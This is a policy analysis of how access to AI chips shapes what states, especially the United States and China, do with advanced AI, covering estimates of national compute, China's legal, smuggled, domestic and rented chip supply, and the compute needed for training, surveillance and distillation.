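# How access to frontier computing power shapes what states do with advanced AI

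## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

Advanced AI runs on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and some states have access to far more of them than others. One state may use its chips to try to build general AI, a system able to do most of the mental work that people do, in the hope of transforming its economy or armed forces. Another may use them to watch its own population by matching faces, reading messages and spotting protest before it spreads. It is an open question whether chip supply helps explain these choices, with well-supplied governments pursuing general AI and poorly supplied ones mainly expanding the surveillance, cyber and propaganda tools they already have.

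Most states do several of these things at once, so a simple division between states that build general AI and states that use AI to watch their citizens is suspect. The division also omits other uses, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic model. *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, draws a different contrast, between a United States "obsessed" with general AI and Chinese firms that compete on efficiency, on adoption, and on building AI into cars, phones and robots. That account does not include surveillance.

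Some analysts skip the question by treating computing power as national power. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) explicitly assume that a nation's total computing capacity determines its power in AI. That may be a fair simplification for working out who could do more, but it leaves little room for what a state chooses to do, and two states with identical chips could run very different programmes.

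### The terms

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Frontier compute is the quantity and quality of chips a developer needs to train leading-edge models. Outsiders often gauge compute by electricity. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has disclosed that its computing fleet had a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The later figure would power roughly 1.5 million average American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development.

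Chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is misleading. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a chip designed by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million. National totals are harder to establish. Epoch AI also acknowledges that H100e is based on peak speed, while a chip's real usefulness depends on the job.

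A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number it uses. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the chip's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. In September 2026, Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US House that would cover AI systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill has not become law. One H100 at peak speed would take about 160 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand would take just under six days. Real runs take longer because chips do not hold their peak speed for long and developers do some of the arithmetic at higher precision.

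Training builds a model once, at great cost. Inference is each later use of the model, such as answering a user. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly equally between inference and a combined category of research and training. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs.

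General AI, or AGI, here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but there is no agreed definition. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models, and judged the AI of the time narrower overall than well-educated people, though far better at some tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects these and other definitions, partly by arguing that human thinking is not general either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows that whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition.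 The systems of 2025 fail the well-educated-adult test, for example, because they store new long-term memories badly, even though they know a great deal.

Politicians have introduced their own terms. Casar's bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", which covers AI that surpasses people in most fields as well as AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. In the same month, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term for now and gives officials 60 days to propose another. In the meantime, "Super Intelligence" can presumably include software an agency already uses, such as a fraud-detection program.

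### Three aims, one stock of chips

A state can want general AI, control tools or diffusion. Control tools are AI for surveillance, policing, censorship, propaganda or cyber operations. Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through industry, public services and daily life, and both sides of the debate often leave it out. China's "AI Plus" initiative, which supports AI in manufacturing, research, education and health care, is a diffusion policy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes the theory behind the initiative, that models fitting a particular commercial demand will pay off sooner than frontier models.

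The same technology can serve more than one of these aims. A language model that summarises medical records can also summarise intercepted messages, and its developer may regard it as a step towards general AI. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that in May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their capabilities on its classified networks, so companies that build for offices and classrooms now also supply the military.

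Chips move between uses even more easily. Google divides its chips among the laboratory that trains its Gemini models, its own products such as search and advertising, and outside customers who rent capacity. Epoch AI tried to rank the main uses across the largest American owners and found the order "quite unclear". SpaceX built data centres for its own AI models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. The five leading American laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch's median estimates. That is well under half of the world total, so a large national stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of a country's effort on general AI.

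The sensible question is therefore how a state divides its effort, and where it sends the next batch of chips when it does not have enough for everything.

### Whose chips, and whose aims

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do. When a government is said to have a great deal of compute, it is mostly owned by companies within its jurisdiction. To use it, the government must rent or buy it, or order or persuade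 the companies to provide it.

Washington chose persuasion in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release; earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

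Observers often take a company's ambition to be its government's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states do (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Neither man sets American policy, though both would like to influence it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology firms promoted the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and places the real race to AGI among "predominantly US-headquartered companies". But lobbying does not fully explain official interest. The same paper quotes an account of background conversations in which President Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private"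 about keeping China from winning.

Chinese companies' aims can also be mistaken for Beijing's. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, both talk about AGI, but Brookings treats them as exceptions in a country whose official policy favours adoption. Whether Beijing itself seeks AGI is in dispute; an essay in The Wire China argues that it does not appear to be racing. Ownership figures can be misread in a similar way. Epoch counts chips as "Chinese" if companies based in China bought them, which does not show that the Chinese government owns them.

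### Evidence, from weakest to strongest

Six kinds of evidence bear on what a state wants from its compute, listed here from least to most revealing: speeches, plans, budgets, chip allocation, tenders and observed use. The order roughly follows how much the state has committed. A speech commits it to little, whereas a system in daily operation has already taken up money, staff and chips. The ranking is a rule of thumb, since a detailed tender can reveal more than a vague sighting of a system in use.

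Speeches and slogans are plentiful but commit governments to little. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, and then allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes that permission as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Leaders can also understate their aims, as Biden's officials' blunter remarks in private suggest, so we can't simply assume that public statements exaggerate them.

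Plans and laws can commit a state to something, but whether they do depends on who wrote them. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People have cited the phrase ever since as evidence of American intent, though it was only a recommendation. In December 2025 Congress passed section 1535 of the annual defence act, which ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to forecast the path to AGI, plan the military's own adoption of advanced AI, and assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon may put part of it in a classified annex.

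Budgets are evidence of a state's priorities, but those of the two largest AI powers are hard to interpret. In the United States, the largest sums are private. Brookings counted $650 billion in AI spending that four companies had announced for 2026. Treating that as state spending would overstate the government's commitment to general AI, but looking only at the federal budget would miss where the activity is. In China, 80% of the competition for government industrial support takes place at the local level, according to CSIS, so the central budget shows only part of that support. Intelligence agencies in both countries also keep much of their spending secret.

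Chip allocation is more direct evidence of what a state does with AI, because a chip that is training one model cannot do anything else at the same time, but few outsiders can see it. Google does not disclose how it divides its fleet, so Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and do not track where chips are, a gap it has begun to fill with a database of chip imports drawn from customs data. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an intelligence service could learn more by watching the electricity use of data centres and keeping lists of a rival's key researchers. It argues that this is worth doing because Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before, and a false belief in a close race could push leaders to take dangerous risks. Even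 a perfect count would not show what the chips are used for, because electricity use looks the same whether a chip is answering a student's question or screening posts for a censor.

In a tender, a police bureau seeking bids on a camera network has to describe what it wants the cameras to do, and often what it will pay. But researchers have studied Chinese tenders far more often than American contracts, many of which are closed. This skews the comparison, because Chinese surveillance is documented in detail while comparable American purchases may leave no public trace. For example, the eight companies' agreements of May 2026 were announced publicly, but the work takes place on classified networks. The June 2026 order also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A shortage of American examples is therefore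 weak evidence of American restraint. A Chinese tender, for its part, doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system or that it worked.

Observed use is the best kind of evidence, but also the kind that depends most on chance. It becomes public through leaks, official inventories and the threat reports in which AI companies describe misuse of their products. Secrecy keeps most military and intelligence use out of all three, so the public record overrepresents police and civilian systems. Companies also report selectively, and some of their reports concern competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported that others copied their models' abilities by training on the models' outputs, and Anthropic named three Chinese laboratories. These accusations may well be right, but the companies have a commercial stake in them.

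For diffusion, the usual substitute for observation is the survey, and surveys disagree badly. CSIS sets three of them side by side:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

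Which country leads depends on which row is used. The last row can support either answer, because the United States has the higher rate of use, but Microsoft's rates imply about 150 million working-age users in China and about 58 million in the United States. Counts of physical equipment are more reliable. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, and the United States had 393,700. But factory robots do not necessarily run on AI, so these counts measure something slightly different from AI use.

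Even good evidence of a state's aims would not show whether its access to computing power caused them. The United States has both the most chips and the companies most committed to general AI, but that commitment may have come first and led the companies to buy the chips. Comparing two large countries at one moment cannot show which came first. A better test would be to find a state whose chip supply changed sharply and see whether its spending and deployments then changed in the direction the theory predicts. Researchers would also have to check that the change in supply came from outside the state. When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings, so part of China's shortage results from Beijing's own policy.

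## How much AI computing power governments can draw on

Analysts count a country's AI chips by who owns them, where they are located, or who can use them over a network. These counts can differ widely. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat spent about $100 million on roughly 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and put them in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. The arrangement is legal under American law, according to ServerNews' *Китайская INF Tech обошла санкции США на доступ к ИИ-чипам NVIDIA Blackwell*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The chips are Indonesian by ownership and location, but an estimate of what Chinese developers can train should include them.

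Epoch AI's numbers for the same country seem to conflict partly because it publishes three kinds of data. Its ownership data classify chips by where the buyer is based, its import data by where the chips end up, and its user data by which developer runs them.

### Shares by country

The most widely quoted estimates of countries' shares of AI computing power come from Epoch AI's dataset of large clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work as one machine. As of May 2025, 74.5% of the total performance of the clusters in the dataset was in the United States, 14.1% in China, 4.8% in the European Union, 1.8% in Norway and 1.4% in Japan.

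These are shares of the clusters that Epoch could find, which held only 10–20% of the world's AI compute. Coverage also varied by chip. The dataset included at least a fifth of Nvidia's H100s, but under 4% of Google's own chips and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Epoch warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more. An error of that size would barely reduce the American lead, but it could change China's share by a third. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

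A newer figure does not depend on finding clusters one by one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* gives Epoch's breakdown by year. The American share of new compute was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but under 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. The difference between 14% and 10% does not show that China's share fell, because the two figures come from different methods. The rise in the American share is better evidence of a widening gap, because it comes from a single series.

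The American lead over China is about 5 to 1 in the cluster data and 7 to 1 in the import data. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a RAND estimate that the lead could be 10 to 1 for high-performance clusters. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. These ratios are compatible because a country can be further behind in the machines that train the largest models than in AI chips overall.

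Other countries' shares could change quickly if their plans go ahead. Epoch AI's table lists a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 20 million H100e, based on little more than the announced power supply. G42, an Emirati company, is to build the campus and operate it with American companies. If the campus reaches that size, the chips will be in the Emirates, but their location alone won't determine who can use them.

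### China's supply, part by part

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the most detailed public count of China's compute. It adds up estimates of the compute from every route by which Chinese organisations get chips.

| Source of supply | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
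| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk compares this with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e worldwide, which gives China about 14%. Without the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, close to Epoch's import-based share. Most of the difference between the 10% and 14% estimates therefore comes from whether rented chips are counted.

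The figures for **legal purchases** are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold. China bought about 116,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, before Washington restricted them in October 2023. It then bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to fit under the stricter limits on arithmetic speed. An H20 counts for only 0.15 of an H100, so together they add about 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch stored data, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models (inference). H100e therefore understates China's capacity for inference. The same problem affects the global figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity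 grew only 2.6-fold.

China's legal supply could have grown much faster in 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that Washington's new rules would allow sales of about 890,000 H200s and similar chips. An H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so those sales would have increased the stock inside China by roughly half. American officials have since called actual shipments "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026).

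Smuggling leaves no reliable records, so estimates of it depend heavily on assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and counted each chip as one H100, although CNAS had assumed that many were slower. For 2025 it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median result was 240,000 H100 equivalents. It rose to 312,000 when ChinaTalk added a single newly reported case, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over chips worth about $2.5 billion.

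Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, Epoch added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, mostly from two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. It then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected only about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, and got 700,000. The combined figure is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s.

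The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch's estimate. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and Epoch chose the middle partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Using Epoch's median in ChinaTalk's calculation would raise China's total only to about 3.05 million, well inside the existing range.

Later evidence supports the view that the trade is large but does not establish its size. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that Bloomberg had found loan documents placing a rack of 72 advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Shipping such chips to China without an American licence has always been illegal.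 Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same month, and the company denies wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026).

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of China's **domestic production**, according to ChinaTalk, with about 1.25 million Ascend chips, or 701,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with 70,500. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least in rated speed. It is uncertain whether Ascend chips reach their rated speed in practice, and ChinaTalk says independent testing is needed to settle the question.

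Huawei's AI computing capacity is small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest. Epoch also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory. This memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the bottleneck because Chinese firms cannot yet make it in quantity. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

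**Rented compute** is the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. Zakaria began with known projects, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. He then added a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that American rules don't limit how much compute a customer can rent remotely, even on the newest chips.

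Chinese companies appear able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies already train their latest models in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this objection looks wrong because a run can take place entirely within one foreign data centre. A reader of the ChinaTalk essay suggested a more plausible obstacle, that Chinese rules restrict sending users' data abroad.

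Nick Corvino, working separately for ChinaTalk, also reached 2.8 million H100e, by estimating workloads instead of counting chips. He calculated that China's AI services need about 237,000 H100e running continuously, or 431,000 at his assumed 55% utilisation of deployed chips. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. He then divided by 0.2, assuming that only 20% of the national fleet is working at any given moment. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for that share, which gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the match between the two essays is weak support for either estimate.

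The Institute for Progress estimates a higher total for China of 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews. That agrees with ChinaTalk on renting but implies about 3.6 million from all other sources, twice ChinaTalk's figure. Some of the difference must come from chips added during 2026. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented and about 65% of the capacity on American-designed chips. If that is right, China's access to compute will keep growing quickly and will still depend on its main rival's technology.

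### China's official figures

Chinese officials publish computing power totals in exaflops (EFLOPS), each equal to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Converting these totals into H100 equivalents (H100e) requires knowing the numerical precision used, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Its peak at 16-bit precision is about 989 trillion operations a second.

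| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| 2030 (forecast) | nearly 10,000 | about 10 million | about 5 million |

The June 2025 figure comes from Tao, who labels it 16-bit. A reader of ChinaTalk found the end-2025 figure in a speech on a Chinese government website. The two most recent rows come from 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report on a computing conference in Hunan, *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), which does not state the precision of its figures.

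Chinese sources differ in the numerical precision they use to state computing power. The Korea Times, relaying Reuters, describes a financing record that lists 1,024 chips as 989 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), which is almost exactly an H100's 16-bit speed per chip. Officials in Xinjiang described a data centre of 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* equates to around 12,000 H100s. That conversion is correct only if the petaflops figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

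China's official figure for the end of 2025 is more likely to be measured at 16-bit precision than at 8-bit. At 16-bit, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China, or 1.4 million without smuggled chips. At 8-bit, it equals only 0.8 million, less than the sum of ChinaTalk's lowest estimates for its three domestic components. The official figure for September 2026, also read at 16-bit, is close to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million only by coincidence, because that total is for an earlier date and includes a million H100e rented abroad. The Institute for Progress's figures are a better comparison, and they imply about a million more H100e inside China than the official count. Officials may be leaving out smuggled chips or some private data centres, though nothing published settles this.

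The 2030 figure of 10,000 EFLOPS is a forecast by Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of the China Centre for Information Industry Development, and does not appear to be a binding target. It is close to the 10,524 EFLOPS that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur predict in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Chinese capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, but would need to grow by only about 37% a year to reach 10,000 EFLOPS by the end of 2030. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both rates held, China would have far more compute in 2030 than now but a smaller share of the world's. Liu also expects inference to take up 85% of China's AI capacity by then.

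### Who holds the chips

Governments own only a small part of this computing power. Five American companies hold 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI found that Google has the most, because of the chips it designs for itself. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from larger companies. The public share of AI supercomputer performance has fallen steeply since 2019 because private machines grew much faster than public ones.

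Public and private computing power are harder to separate in China. Tom's Hardware, relaying Bloomberg, reported in July 2025 on plans for 39 data centres with about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, of which roughly 80,500 would go to a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The developers had no legal way to buy the chips. State money also goes into private facilities. The Korea Times describes 128 servers worth $57 million that an arm of AVIC, the state aerospace and defence group, financed and leased to a private cloud company. The Business Times reports that a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency made a 90 million yuan loan involving a server with restricted Blackwell chips. In both deals, public bodies helped pay for compute that ownership data would class as private, though neither deal shows that the state uses the equipment.

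### How governments use chips they do not own

The simplest way for a government to get computing power is to pay for it, by renting time in a commercial data centre, buying access to a finished model, or buying chips outright. Most governments can afford modest amounts. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwells, $100 million buys the equivalent of nearly 6,000 H100s, before the cost of buildings and power. A state with friendly suppliers is limited more by money than by the number of chips within its borders. The American military's agreements with eight AI companies are similar purchases that cover models and services as well as computing time.

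Subsidy gives a government less immediate control but shapes what companies build. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese support that includes subsidised compute, an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and a national network meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. If the network works as intended, officials could direct work to chips that the state never bought. RAND also found waste, including inefficient allocation of chips to companies. The Business Times reports that Beijing aims to spend 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of technology such as chips. That requirement supports Beijing's goal of independence from American suppliers, even if the local chips are slower.

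Licences and permits let a government set conditions without paying. In permit documents, the developers in Xinjiang and Qinghai told local authorities which chips they planned to install, so officials could have refused. Washington also uses licences to set conditions on chips sold abroad. Its 2026 rules require Chinese buyers of the H200 to adopt procedures that support compliance with the export restrictions, according to ServerNews. IAPS argues that such conditions cannot work because nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips once they are in China, and that military users would benefit from sales to civilian firms. Chinese customers who rent chips abroad avoid even these conditions. A Biden-era rule would have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025 before it took full effect, as Jacobs notes.

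Governments may also be able to compel companies to provide computing time. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies put national defence contracts ahead of other orders. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Both laws are broad enough that a government could try to use them for this purpose, although companies might resist, more openly in the United States than in China.

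Governments have much less power to compel companies abroad, which affects how much of China's supply its government can rely on. Beijing can give orders to a data centre in Shanghai but not to an Indonesian or American company that rents chips to a Chinese firm in Jakarta or Johor, and Washington could make that company end the contract. Lawyers cited by ServerNews say that American rules already forbid using the Jakarta chips for military intelligence or weapons development. Over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is rented this way. This rented compute can help Chinese companies train better models, which the state may later use at home, but a police force or army planning for a crisis would do better to count on the 1.8 million H100e inside the country.

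## How much computing power each use needs

About 6% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China would be enough to train a model the size of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Under 1% would be enough to read everything China's population writes. But having a language model watch every camera in China second by second would take more chips than the world had at the end of 2025.

These comparisons depend on a few inputs. A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, it performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses for that token. The comparisons assume a model with 30 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than the 37 billion that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists for the Chinese reasoning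 model DeepSeek-R1. Each token therefore requires 60 billion operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the comparisons assume it sustains 40% of that when training a model and 30% when running one. They also assume a price of $2 an hour per H100. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which works out at slightly less than that hourly price across the fleet that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates.

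### Training a frontier model

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by outside estimates. On the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in about 145 days, and renting them would cost around $700 million. With 10,000 H100s, it would take four years. The compute used in frontier runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so the model would be badly out of date by the time it was ready.

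A state that will accept a model behind the frontier needs far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's models on some tests, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Two thousand H100s could perform that many in two months.

The final training run uses only a small part of the computing power a frontier laboratory needs. A run the size of Grok 4's uses about 40,000 H100-years, or 2% of what OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet of 1.7 million H100e could supply in a year. Much of the rest goes to serving users and to experiments that test whether new methods still work at larger scale. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, also takes a lot of compute. American firms now use more than half of their compute for it and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends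 on copying American AI*.

In theory, a laboratory that follows others can skip some experiments. Epoch AI looked for this in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). MiniMax's spending fits the idea, but Zhipu's does not. Epoch calls the evidence inconclusive because there are so few companies to compare. Both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

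China therefore has enough chips for a Grok 4-sized training run many times over, but OpenAI alone was using nearly as much compute at the end of 2025 as ChinaTalk counts inside China. A government could partly make up for having less compute by concentrating its chips in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute in a single project matters more than the national total, and puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%, against 5–10% for OpenAI. But moving chips to a national project takes them away from other users.

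### What a compute advantage is worth

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Institute for Progress estimate of how many months of lead American laboratories get from having more compute. The estimate starts from the top American laboratories' 16-to-1 advantage in compute over the Chinese ones, counting chips the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

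If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings of a little over three months each. A tenfold advantage would then give about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates one to two years for the same advantage. AI Futures Project expects only three to six months from a fivefold advantage, compared with seven or eight at the institute's rate, but in the project's scenario China also concentrates its chips. These conversions are too rough to be reliable to the nearest month.

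The gap outsiders can measure is smaller than 13 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk adds two months because American laboratories often keep their best models in-house before release. It also suspects that copying of all kinds, including cheap second-hand training data and stolen secrets, saves Chinese laboratories somewhat more than 6.5 months. Added to the seven-month average, these adjustments imply that China would be more than 15 months behind without copying. That is longer than the compute gap predicts, so either something besides compute holds Chinese laboratories back or one of the adjustments is too large.

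### Distillation

CNAS (2026) notes that developers ordinarily use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale, unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary. Distillation saves a follower compute because the leader has already done the trial and error. For example, an American laboratory may use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve hard mathematics problems, and a Chinese laboratory can then train on the worked solutions.

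The training step in distillation takes very little computing power. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over that data with a 32-billion-parameter model would take a single H100 about 530 hours. That excludes the computing power needed to train the base model first. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%, and 62.1% on a graduate-level science test where R1 scored 71.5%. A version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8% on the science test, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

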